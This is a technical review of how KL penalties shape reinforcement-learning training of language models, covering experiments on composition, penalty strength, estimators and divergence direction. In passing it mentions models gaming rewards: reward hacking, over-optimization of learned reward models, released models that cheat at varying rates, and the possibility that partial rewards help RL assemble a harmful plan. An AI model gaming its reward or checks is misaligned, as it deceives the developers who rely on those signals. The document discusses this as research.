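Suppose a task takes twelve steps and the base model picks the right step with probability 0.2 each time. It completes the task about once in 244 million attempts, but a two-step version once in 25. If training on short versions raises the probability of each right step, the model can start to solve longer versions.

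| Chance of each right step | Steps in the rewarded chain | Chance of completing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 13% |
| 0.85 | 12 | 14% |

The model does not have to find anything rarer than one response in 25 at any stage. The example assumes that a step learned in a short chain transfers fully to a long one. In the string experiment it transferred only partly, since accuracy roughly halved with each added function.

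A KL penalty that allows a skill on short problems can suppress it when training moves on to long ones. Always completing the two-step chain requires a KL divergence of 3.2 nats from the base model, and always completing the twelve-step chain requires 19.3, but both earn a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the best policy completes the short chain 99.9% of the time and the long one 0.009% of the time. Lowering β to 0.05 raises the long chain's completion rate to 67%.

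Developers could avoid much of this by resetting the reference model between stages. They could also train only on short chains and rely on generalization, because the penalty applies only to prompts used in training.

### When the right step earns no credit

Training on short chains works only if a right step makes success more likely. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, state this condition precisely. Their simplified model already knows a set of operations and chooses one at each step, and a checker sees only the final result. They define a task-advantage ratio for each operation:

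ρ = P(success | operation chosen) / P(success | operation not chosen)

Training on successful responses makes an operation more likely if its ratio ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. Suppose that at every step, ρ stays at or above 1 + α for the right operation, for some fixed α > 0, and below 1 for every wrong operation. Then the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the chain's length.

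Some problems give almost no such advantage. In a parity problem, the model must multiply a hidden subset of d numbers, each 1 or −1. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so a model that chooses nearly all the right numbers scores no better than one that chooses at random. For a base model that chooses at random, α is 1/2^(d−1), and learning can take exponentially long. If each mistake instead halves the chance of success, α is at least 1 however long the chain is. Barzilai and colleagues think ordinary reasoning problems are more like this second case.

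Training can also settle on a poor solution that is easy to find. In one example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. The checker accepts 11 after either prompt but accepts 22 only after the prompt 1. Always writing 11 earns full reward, and always writing 22 earns half on average.

Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step, whatever the prompt. After a first digit of 1, it succeeds with probability p, because the second digit must also be 1. After a first digit of 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio of the two is 2p/(1 − p), which exceeds 1 only if p is above 1/3. At p = 0.4, the success probabilities are 0.4 after a 1 and 0.3 after a 2, and training converges on the full solution. At p = 0.3, they are 0.3 and 0.35, so training favors 2 even though 1 is the right digit. This lowers p, which widens the gap, and the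 average reward gets stuck at 1/2.

The model gets trapped even though 11 isn't rare. At p = 0.3, it writes 11 in 9% of its responses and is rewarded every time. Barzilai and colleagues left out a KL penalty because it limits adaptation to new problem structures, but adding one wouldn't prevent the trap. The penalty has zero gradient at the starting point, where the reward already pushes the model the wrong way. However, the trap depends on the model ignoring the prompt. A real model could learn to write 22 after one prompt and 11 after the other.

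### Partial credit on problems with no successes

In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues tested whether RL could start from no observed successes. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzle families. In the HAS family, the factory must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colors.

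Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the starting model, solved none of these puzzles within 128 attempts each. Over the 100 test puzzles, that would be 12,800 failures, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,300. Ordinary RL with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. Progress on this reward soon leveled off, but the model had changed enough to produce a few complete solutions, though only rarely. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

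Sun and colleagues describe the sudden rise as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy, but the curve alone doesn't show that. Each step used 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.1% gives less than one success per step on average, and a rate of 1% gives about eight. More successes give training more to reinforce, so the success rate could rise slowly and then rapidly without any sudden insight.

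The published examples also suggest that the strategy was familiar. Before RL, the model already proposed a state machine that tracked how much of the sequence it had matched. Its program rejected a tape at the first mismatch and left out the keyword that declares each node. After RL, its program responded to a mismatch by returning to an earlier state, and it used the correct syntax. Computer scientists have long searched text this way, and the model had probably read about it. The language was new, though, and successful programs were extremely rare before RL.

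Partial credit didn't always work. On PREPEND, a harder family in which the factory adds colors to the front of the tape, the share of test cases passed rose a little, but the model never found a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles helped only if they were related to the target. Training first on puzzles about matching patterns led to near-mastery of HAS, but equally difficult puzzles about binary numbers did not.

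The team tested transfer with programs that simulate bouncing objects. After training on six separate features, such as rotating containers and gravity, the model scored 60–70% on combinations of them, up from near zero. This suggests that training doesn't always have to reward combinations directly, although in *OMEGA*, RL on separate mathematical skills produced little composition. Sun and colleagues point out that a program can combine features by merging modules, whereas a mathematical problem may require a new line of reasoning. Scores fell to single digits on much harder versions of the same features. They stayed near zero on scenes arranged to produce perfectly periodic motion, which required a different kind of solution.

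DELTA's runs had no KL penalty either. By the odds formula, the best policy at β = 0.05 would still make all but extremely rare programs common. At β = 0.1, it would do so only for programs that started out more common than one in 22,000, and the failed attempts don't show whether the HAS solutions were that common. A penalty could also have interfered during training, because while successes were rare, it would have kept pulling the model back toward a starting point where it had none.

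### How much the model has to know already

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pretraining in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every required step was also correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

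RL didn't raise pass@128 on problems of the lengths used in pretraining, because the models already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models sometimes solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting models had almost never solved. Training directly on the longest problems did not produce these gains. Zhang and colleagues argue that RL extends a skill when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are hard but still solvable, and that this explains much of the disagreement over benchmarks.

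A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from an unfamiliar setting. Pretraining covered problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as a school. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to extend the model's skill to it. At 1%, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations. One percent of this corpus is about 100 million tokens, and the threshold could be very different for a larger model or a more varied corpus.

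These runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. That is too weak to matter much for the best policy, since even a behavior with a one-in-a-billion probability under the base model would incur a penalty of only 0.02 against a reward of 1. The gains show that RL can extend a skill despite a weak penalty, but not what happens under a strong one.

### Cases where RL added no new strategy

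*Select and Improve* reports the most relevant negative result, using a stronger penalty of β = 0.05. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic problems with relabeled numbers, in which it had to find either the result, which suits working forward, or an unknown starting value, which suits working backward. The researchers taught the model one or both methods on short problems, then applied RL to longer ones.

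The model that started with both methods learned which to use and reached at least 95% accuracy. Models that started with only one never discovered the other. Their accuracy leveled off at about 60% (forward) or 50% (backward), with essentially no improvement on the type of problem their method handled badly.

The penalty probably wasn't the main reason training didn't produce a backward method. If the forward-only model solved about a fifth of the second type, a reliable backward method would have had a reward advantage of about 0.8. At β = 0.05, that advantage is enough to make a method with a starting probability of one in nine million as common as the old one. The longest runs sampled about 256,000 responses, so they would probably have missed a method that rare with or without a penalty.

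Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, also found that RL produced little composition. Their models wrote short programs that transform colored grids. After supervised training on one-step programs only, RL produced no two-step solutions. Supervised training with 250 two-step examples raised pass@64 on two-step problems from 0% to 33.6%. RL then raised pass@64 by about two points but didn't improve the pass rate with 256 or more samples, and success on three-step and four-step programs stayed flat. Ma and Anand don't report a KL setting.

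They also found that the examples helped only if no single step could produce the same result. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by half a turn, so a model can solve that combination in one step. With an 8-billion-parameter model, pass@64 was 18.3% after training on true combinations and 0.6% after training on ones with shortcuts. The string experiment may contain shortcuts too, because removing repeated letters leaves many short strings unchanged, so a model could ignore that function and still be right.

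The failure from one-step training is easy to reconcile with the string results, because the string model started with some successes on nested functions and the grid models apparently had none. The lack of progress on longer programs is harder to explain, but it may depend on how the parts fit together. Park and colleagues found that models in Countdown learned shallow, balanced combinations before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the latter.

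### Which kinds of novelty were reachable

The strongest evidence of novelty is for new combinations of familiar steps, which RL produced in tasks involving strings, simulations and arithmetic. The gains in *Composition-RL* on chains of ordinary mathematics problems also held for a 30-billion-parameter model, which scored 78%, compared with 58% after ordinary RL.

RL also reached some behaviors too rare to appear in the researchers' samples, but only with help from partial credit or easier problems. DELTA is the clearest case, but it tested only 128 attempts per puzzle, and some starting models in the benchmark studies needed thousands to catch up. None of the experiments shows RL reaching an output with a starting probability of exactly zero.

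Success was much less common when the task required a different kind of method. The models failed on periodic motion and didn't invent the missing arithmetic strategy. These were fairly small models with short training runs, so larger ones might do better. The tasks were also unusually favorable to RL because they had separable steps and exact checkers. An open research problem may have no score for partial progress, and researchers may not know beforehand which skills its solution combines. The experiments didn't test whether RL can assemble a harmful plan from harmless steps, although partial rewards could make such a plan easier to find in the same way.

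## Experiments that change or remove the penalty

Many of the runs described so far had no KL penalty or used only one strength, so only a calculation could show what a different penalty would have done. Some researchers have tested this directly by changing the penalty and keeping the rest of training the same. In most of these experiments, a weaker penalty gave more accurate models, but removing it completely wasn't always best. Models trained without a penalty often stayed close to their starting point anyway.

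### A few tokens that decide the outcome

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch to add numbers of up to N digits and write out its working. They then used RL to teach it to add numbers with one or two more digits, rewarding only a correct final answer.

Success depended on a handful of tokens at the point where the model copies out the digits and has to handle one more digit than it has ever seen. It tended to treat the number as shorter than it was, and it never recovered from that mistake. The pretrained model was also unusually uncertain at these tokens. On a scale where 1 means complete certainty, its score there was 0.33 below its average elsewhere when N was 3, and 0.13 below when N was 7.

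Vassoyan and colleagues therefore weighted the penalty at each token by

(1 − H/H_max)^k

where H is the entropy of the pretrained model's prediction at that token, H_max is the highest entropy possible and k is a constant. With 20 possible characters and k = 10, a token on which the pretrained model is evenly split between two characters gets a weight of 0.07. A token with a certainty score of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.90.

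In the main comparison, the model had learned sums of up to seven digits, and RL then trained it on eight-digit sums. It did significantly better with the weighted penalty than with the standard one. Its probability of making the right choice at a critical token rose and stayed high under the weighted penalty, whereas under the standard penalty it rose but kept falling back to its starting level.

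This is the same problem of uneven data as in the maze experiments, but in text. The weighted penalty behaves a little like a support constraint, because it penalizes plausible alternatives lightly and implausible ones heavily. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that when the pretrained model is confidently wrong, the penalty discourages correcting the mistake at nearly full strength.

The penalty wasn't the only obstacle. Models pretrained on longer numbers started RL with higher accuracy, but their accuracy tended to level off. Their remaining errors were mostly copying mistakes, which vary more from one sum to the next than the critical tokens do and may take much longer to correct. The experiment covers only one small model and one task.

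### Lowering β on mathematics

In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained three models on mathematics with two penalty strengths and with no penalty. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three competition exams and for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@16, in percent.

| Test | Before RL | β = 0.01 | β = 0.0001 | No penalty |
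|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.5 / 45.6 | 36.9 / 56.7 | 45.3 / 71.1 | 40.9 / 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.6 / 40.0 | 29.3 / 48.9 | 35.8 / 56.7 | 32.2 / 52.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 9.4 / 21.1 | 12.1 / 26.7 | 16.0 / 32.2 | 16.6 / 32.2 |
| MATH-500 (Llama) | 38.2 / 76.3 | 49.0 / 78.1 | 50.9 / 78.5 | 51.5 / 76.9 |

Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.0001 improved first-attempt accuracy on every test. Removing the penalty made little further difference and may have reduced accuracy on the two AIME exams, although a four-point gap on a 30-problem exam is about one problem. Sixteen attempts are too few to show whether the models lost rare solutions, which often took hundreds of samples to appear in earlier benchmark tests.

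The penalty at β = 0.01 must have made results worse by interfering with the training process. The formula for the best policy doesn't explain the drop, because at that strength and with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰. It would therefore solve practically every problem that the starting model could ever solve.

The penalty probably does so in two ways. When all eight rollouts for a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, the reward gives no signal, so the penalty alone moves the weights, back toward the reference model. Long responses also accumulate drift unrelated to correctness. A drift of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 82 nats over 4,096 tokens, the longest response allowed in training. This subtracts 0.82 from a reward of 1 at β = 0.01, but only 0.008 at β = 0.0001.

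Mittal and colleagues also report that training was steadier at lower β. That finding comes mostly from runs in which they had raised the reference model's probabilities to a power α above 1, making its likely outputs even more likely. With α = 4 and β = 0.01, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 34.0% and ended at 24.1%, below the starting model's accuracy. With an ordinary reference model, the final checkpoint was about as good as the best one at both penalty strengths. A stronger penalty toward a poor reference does more damage, as the robot experiments with overconfident references also showed.

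### When training accuracy rises and test accuracy falls

A stronger penalty might still be useful late in a run, when a model starts to overfit. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a penalty until its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked. After that, its reward on the training problems kept rising while its accuracy on the exam fell. The same checker graded both, so the model was learning habits that worked only on the training problems rather than exploiting a faulty reward.

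They resumed training from the peak checkpoint with a KL penalty, using that checkpoint as the reference model. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy rose briefly but still fell. With β = 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. When they used the original base model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly.

The formula does fit the strongest setting here, β = 1. With a reward of 1, the best policy can multiply the odds of a correct answer by only e, or about 2.7. A success rate of 50% on a problem could rise to 73%, and a rate of 10% could rise to 23%. These figures are approximate because the training algorithm rescales rewards. So a β of 1 probably caps improvement directly, while a β of 0.01 mostly slows or misdirects it.

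Huang and colleagues also measured the divergence in both directions after 100 further steps. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL, which the penalty targets, but had much less effect on the forward KL, which measures how much of the reference model's behavior the policy has dropped. They conclude that the policy had collapsed onto a few shortcuts that were common enough under the reference model to incur only a small penalty.

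Their own method, ARMOR, drops the penalty. It adds one correct response from the reference model to each group of rollouts and treats the policy and the reference model as a mixture. In the mixture, the policy has a weight of α and the reference model has the rest. This changes the clipping rule, so that a token's probability can rise in one update to

(1 + ε) π_old + ε · [(1 − α)/α] · π_ref

where π_old is its probability before the update. Suppose ε = 0.2, α = 0.9, and a token has fallen to 0.1% under the policy but has a probability of 30% under the reference model. Ordinary clipping lets it rise to 0.12%, while this rule lets it rise to 0.79%. A token that is rare under both models gains almost nothing extra. ARMOR kept accuracy rising for longer than the unpenalized run, but it did so mainly by making it easier to keep or recover known solutions.

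### One name for several penalties

These experiments are hard to compare because two that report the same penalty may have used different ones in training. Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, so training code estimates it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimator can give the right value on average and still push the model in the wrong direction.

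They study two common estimators of the reverse KL, k1 and k3. For each sampled token, let r be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Then k1 is −ln r, and k3 is r − 1 − ln r, which is never negative and varies less from sample to sample. In the earlier example, the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy gives them 0.5 each. Both estimators average 0.511 nats there, which is the correct reverse KL.

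A change to the policy alters this average in two ways. It changes the estimate for each token, and it changes how often each token turns up. If the developer subtracts the estimate from the reward, the RL algorithm takes account only of the second effect. If the developer adds the estimate to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), the software takes account only of the first. Whether leaving one out matters depends on the estimator:

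| Estimator | Where it goes | What it does on average |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | reward | applies the intended reverse KL penalty |
| k1 | loss | nothing, but adds noise |
| k3 | reward | pushes in a wrong direction |
| k3 | loss | applies a forward KL penalty at each token |

The last row is the usual setup in GRPO, so many papers that report a reverse KL penalty may have trained with something closer to a forward KL penalty.

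The difference is large for rare behavior. The next table shows how strongly each version pushes token B's raw score back down, before multiplying by β, when the policy chooses B half the time.

| Reference probability of B | Reverse KL | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| One in a million | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| One in a billion | 5.2 | 0.50 |

If B earns a reward of 1 and the alternative earns nothing, the reward pushes B up by 0.25. At β = 0.1 and a reference probability of one in a billion, the true reverse KL penalty pushes B down by 0.52, which outweighs the reward. The k3 version pushes it down by only 0.05, so B keeps rising until it reaches 90%. The earlier calculations on what each constraint permits showed the same gap between forward and reverse KL. For a behavior that depends on one very unlikely token, the odds formula could greatly overstate how much a GRPO run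 with this code restrains the model.

Shah and colleagues tested all four setups on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with β between 0.05 and 1. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested, and putting k1 in the loss made several runs unstable. The other two setups were stable and gave better results at lower β. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss for both models. For Qwen, the average relative gain was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which the model was not trained on.

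They also found a case where some penalty was clearly better than none. Large training systems often save time by learning from responses that a slightly older version of the policy wrote. When the responses were many updates old, training without a penalty became unstable, while k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, both at β = 0.005, kept it stable. Old responses add another source of error because they don't come from the current policy. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how to weight the samples so that each version of the penalty gets its intended gradient.

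The ARMOR result doesn't seem to depend on this choice. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated their tests with another estimator, half the squared log ratio, which gives the correct reverse KL gradient when used in the loss.

### Charging for what the model drops

Reverse KL penalizes a policy only slightly when it stops giving some of its old answers, so several groups have tried divergences that penalize this more. They call these divergences mass-covering.

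Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* that reverse KL confines a policy to the base model's support, while forward KL allows it to move outside. Their method, RAPO, uses a forward KL penalty and flattens the reference model on responses that earn low rewards. RAPO-light uses the forward KL penalty alone. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and measured pass@1,024, in percent.

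| Method | 3B, AIME 2024 | 3B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.6 | 60.0 | 77.7 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, reverse KL | 65.6 | 64.6 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| RAPO-light | 66.1 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 80.0 |
| RAPO | 63.0 | 65.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |

In every column, some version of RAPO beat both the base model and GRPO, but the best version varied from column to column. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with forward KL alone solved about four more problems than the base model on one exam and about three fewer on the other. Results this inconsistent could easily be due to chance.

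Deng and colleagues also tested the models on problems that the base model had failed 2,048 times. The 7-billion-parameter RAPO model scored 35% on those from AIME 2024 and 48% on those from AIME 2025, compared with 25% and 17% for GRPO. The base model's scores imply that there were at most six such problems from AIME 2024 and ten from AIME 2025, so RAPO's advantage is less than one problem on the first exam and at most about three on the second. As in the earlier AIME tests, lucky guesses may account for some of that advantage, especially as RAPO's objective includes a bonus for varied output.

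Two further problems make it hard to attribute RAPO's gains to the direction of the KL. The GRPO baseline uses the standard penalty, so if its code puts k3 in the loss, it was already training under a forward KL at each token. RAPO also estimates the forward KL from the policy's samples, which rarely contain the answers that the policy has dropped. Suppose the reference model gives an answer 10% of the time and the policy now gives it once in a million. That answer should add about 1.2 nats to the forward KL, but it adds almost nothing to the estimate until it is sampled, when the estimate jumps by about a million.

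Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, avoid that problem by sampling from the reference model before training starts. Their method, DPH-RL, sorts the training problems by how often the reference model solves them. On problems the reference model nearly always solves, DPH-RL trains the policy to keep giving that model's correct answers, which amounts to a forward KL penalty. On the rest, it applies ordinary RL with no penalty. Another version replaces forward KL with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average and treats them symmetrically.

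The table shows scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training to write database queries in SQL. Bird is the benchmark closest to the training data, and Spider is another SQL benchmark. The last column is the average of pass@8, pass@16 and pass@64 scores on six tests of mathematics, which the training did not cover. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
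|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, reverse KL preserved coverage about as well as forward KL, and both did better than no penalty. DPH-RL's clear advantage was on the other tasks, where it kept nearly all of the model's mathematical ability and more of its coverage on Spider. No method matched the starting model's pass@16 on either SQL benchmark. But with a 32-billion-parameter model that already specialized in SQL, the JS version raised pass@16 on Bird from the starting model's 79.8% to 81.9%.

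The experiment changes both the divergence and the problems it applies to. Applying a penalty only to solved problems could help regardless of the divergence's direction, because the model remains unpenalized on problems where it still has something to learn. In the benchmark studies, Zhou reported gains from the opposite rule, which applies a penalty only to problems the base model rarely solves, but those measurements had errors.

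*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), however, reports that reverse KL worked better than forward KL when training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept the model's output more varied than was useful. Forward KL is therefore not reliably better, even on the kind of task for which the RAPO paper recommends it.

### Does the direction of the KL decide variety?

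Li and colleagues name reverse KL as a primary cause of lost variety. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree and argue that the outcome depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference model. The usual intuition that reverse KL favors one peak and forward KL covers them all applies to a model trained to imitate a fixed target. In penalized RL, the penalty also helps determine the target, and either direction of KL can produce a target that puts nearly all its probability in one place.

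One reason is that small differences in reward become enormous at low β. At β = 0.001, an answer that scores 0.01 more than another becomes 22,000 times as common relative to it under reverse KL. The other reason is the one worked out earlier, that equally rewarded answers keep the proportions that they had in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, called MARA, chooses one good and common answer as an anchor, z, and raises the reward of every other good answer y to

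r(z) + β ln [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

which makes all the good answers equally likely under the best policy. They report that this increased variety without lowering quality, in language models and in a model that designs molecules, and that it worked with either direction of KL. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise blames the goal of maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability.

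The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the policy that training should reach, while Li and colleagues report what happened during training. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and both earn full reward. With either a forward or a reverse KL penalty, the best policy keeps that six-to-one ratio, but a real run can lose B by chance.

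The direction of the KL penalty then strongly affects recovery. If B's probability has fallen to one in a million, a reverse KL penalty barely pushes it back up, because the push is proportional to that probability. A forward KL penalty computed on the reference model's answers pushes about 8,000 times harder, because B still makes up 10% of those answers. This would explain why DPH-RL preserves old skills even though forward KL does not particularly favor variety at the optimum. It also suggests that where the samples come from matters more than which divergence is used.

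They disagree about the cause of lost variety, but most of the evidence suggests that reverse KL is not to blame. In the SQL table, the runs with no penalty lost at least as much coverage on Bird as the reverse KL run, as did the unpenalized runs in the benchmark studies. The reverse KL run had the worst mathematics score, 48.5% compared with about 52% without a penalty, so reverse KL may sometimes worsen forgetting on unrelated tasks.

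### References that move

A fixed reference model becomes a worse guide as the policy improves, so resets, such as those in ProRL, replace it from time to time. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the original model to rewrite the policy's response to each question with as few changes as possible. If the edited version earns a higher reward, the policy is also trained to produce it. A good response comes back unchanged and adds almost no constraint.

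They compared this with a standard KL penalty and with no constraint, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on dialogue and programming. Under the standard penalty, the reward and the KL divergence leveled off early. Without a constraint, the reward rose and then collapsed as the divergence rose sharply. With the editor, the reward and the divergence both kept rising. In a separate test with a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model, the version trained with the editor scored about 31% higher in relative terms than DAPO, an algorithm with no KL penalty, averaged over four benchmarks.

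This shows that a policy can move far from its starting point without collapsing. It is weaker evidence that the penalty had been blocking discovery, because besides constraining the policy, the editor supplies responses that have already beaten the policy's own, which amounts to additional search. In the dialogue task, the reward also came from a learned reward model, so some of the rise may be over-optimization.

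A different approach is to keep the fixed reference and add a second penalty toward the current policy, which limits the size of each update. This is the method of DAR, from *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026). If the penalties have strengths β₁ (toward the reference) and β₂ (toward the current policy, π_t), the best policy in each round is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^w · π_t(y)^(1−w) · exp[r(y)/(β₁ + β₂)], where w = β₁/(β₁ + β₂)

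Suppose both penalties have strength 0.05 and a behavior has a reward advantage of 1. After one round, the behavior's odds are e¹⁰ times its odds under the reference model. The factor rises to e¹⁵ after two rounds and e^17.5 after three, and approaches e²⁰, the same factor that a single penalty of 0.05 toward the reference gives. The second penalty slows the policy down but doesn't change where it ends up, whereas resets let the odds grow without limit.

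Experiments with DAR also compared forward and reverse KL for the second penalty, with a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. Forward KL made training smoother, but reverse KL produced a better final model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) goes further toward a moving reference by using a running average of the policy's own weights. Because this anchor eventually follows the policy, it limits how fast the policy can move but not how far.

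### How far a model moves with no penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that RL keeps a model fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty, which suggests that the penalty is not the only thing keeping it there. They trained dozens of models from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, varying the settings and using either GRPO with no KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models had a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model than the supervised models did. The RL models' scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while the supervised models lost much more of their earlier ability.

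This is likely because RL learns from the policy's own samples. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. If training makes successful answers more common but keeps their proportions, the model ends up using A 75% of the time and B 25%. Its divergence from the original model is then 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. Supervised training on examples that all use method B would produce a divergence of 2.3 nats, and examples of a rarer method would produce a larger one.

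Shenfeld and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that RL of this kind settles on the closest successful policy even without a penalty. They also tested whether RL's advantage comes from learning from failures, which supervised training doesn't do. A version of RL that used only successes stayed just as close to the starting model, so the advantage seems to come from training on the model's own samples.

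In a small image-labeling task, researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting model's own predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. Across methods, divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting very well in this experiment (R² = 0.96) and fairly well in the language models (R² = 0.71). *Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that models diverge less and forget less under GRPO than under supervised training, but it finds a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so divergence is an imperfect predictor of forgetting.

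*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the next-token predictions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after RL, at each position in responses that the trained models wrote to AIME 2024 problems. The predictions were practically unchanged at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% after SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at far more positions. Where RL changed them, it mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model, although DAPO sometimes overrode a confident prediction.

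These few changes accounted for most of the improvement. When the team replaced a small share of the base model's tokens with the RL model's during generation, accuracy rose toward the RL model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the RL model's responses lowered accuracy to the base model's level. This fits the addition experiment, where a few critical tokens determined whether the answer was right.

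A sparse change can still be large. If a policy differs from the base model by an average of 0.1 nats at 17% of the positions in a 5,000-token response, the total is 85 nats, far more than the 20.7 nats needed to make a one-in-a-billion behavior certain. The results show that most individual predictions stay the same, but whole responses may still be ones that the base model would almost never write.

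Removing the penalty therefore doesn't remove the pull toward the base model. The base model supplies the first samples, each update starts from the previous policy, and the reward can strengthen only answers that the model samples. In the idealized case, RL with no penalty even converges to the same policy as RL with a very weak one, because as β goes to zero, the best penalized policy comes to produce only the base model's successful answers, in their original proportions. That would explain why Mittal and colleagues saw so little difference between β = 0.0001 and no penalty.

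Without a penalty, a run still searches mainly among outputs the base model was already likely to produce, but it has less protection against going wrong because nothing brings the model back once it has moved. The unconstrained dialogue run collapsed, and the unpenalized mathematics run in the ARMOR experiments lost accuracy after its peak.

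## What developers do and what their released models show

Most of the recent published training recipes that reward checked answers use no KL penalty or a very weak one, while the penalty remains standard when the reward is learned. Released models cheat at very different rates, and AI systems have produced new mathematics, but neither fact is much evidence about the penalty, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't routinely publish whether they use one on their leading models or how strong it is.

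### Who keeps the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β to reach it. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, the controller raises β by up to 2% after each update if the divergence is above the target and lowers it by up to 2% if it is below. If the divergence stayed at 12 nats with a target of 6, β would double in about 35 updates. A developer using this method knows roughly how far the policy will end up from the reference model. Later recipes mostly keep β constant, so the final divergence depends on how much reward the policy can gain by moving away from the reference model.

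The table covers two older recipes that use learned rewards, InstructGPT and Llama 2, and some later ones that rely mainly on checked answers or completed tasks. The entries for GLM-5, Kimi and TMax follow Lambert's account, and the others follow the developers' technical reports.

| Recipe | β | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | 0.02 | limits over-optimization of the reward model |
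| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | 0.005 or 0.01, by model size | stability, less reward hacking |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0.001, with resets | balances exploration and stability |
| DAPO (ByteDance and Tsinghua, 2025) | none | long reasoning moves the model far from its start anyway |
| Magistral (Mistral, 2025) | none | the policy drifts anyway, and a reference copy costs computing time |
| ScaleRL (Meta and others, 2025) | none | follows other large training runs |
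| Olmo 3 (Ai2, 2025) | none | freer updates, with no over-optimization or instability seen |
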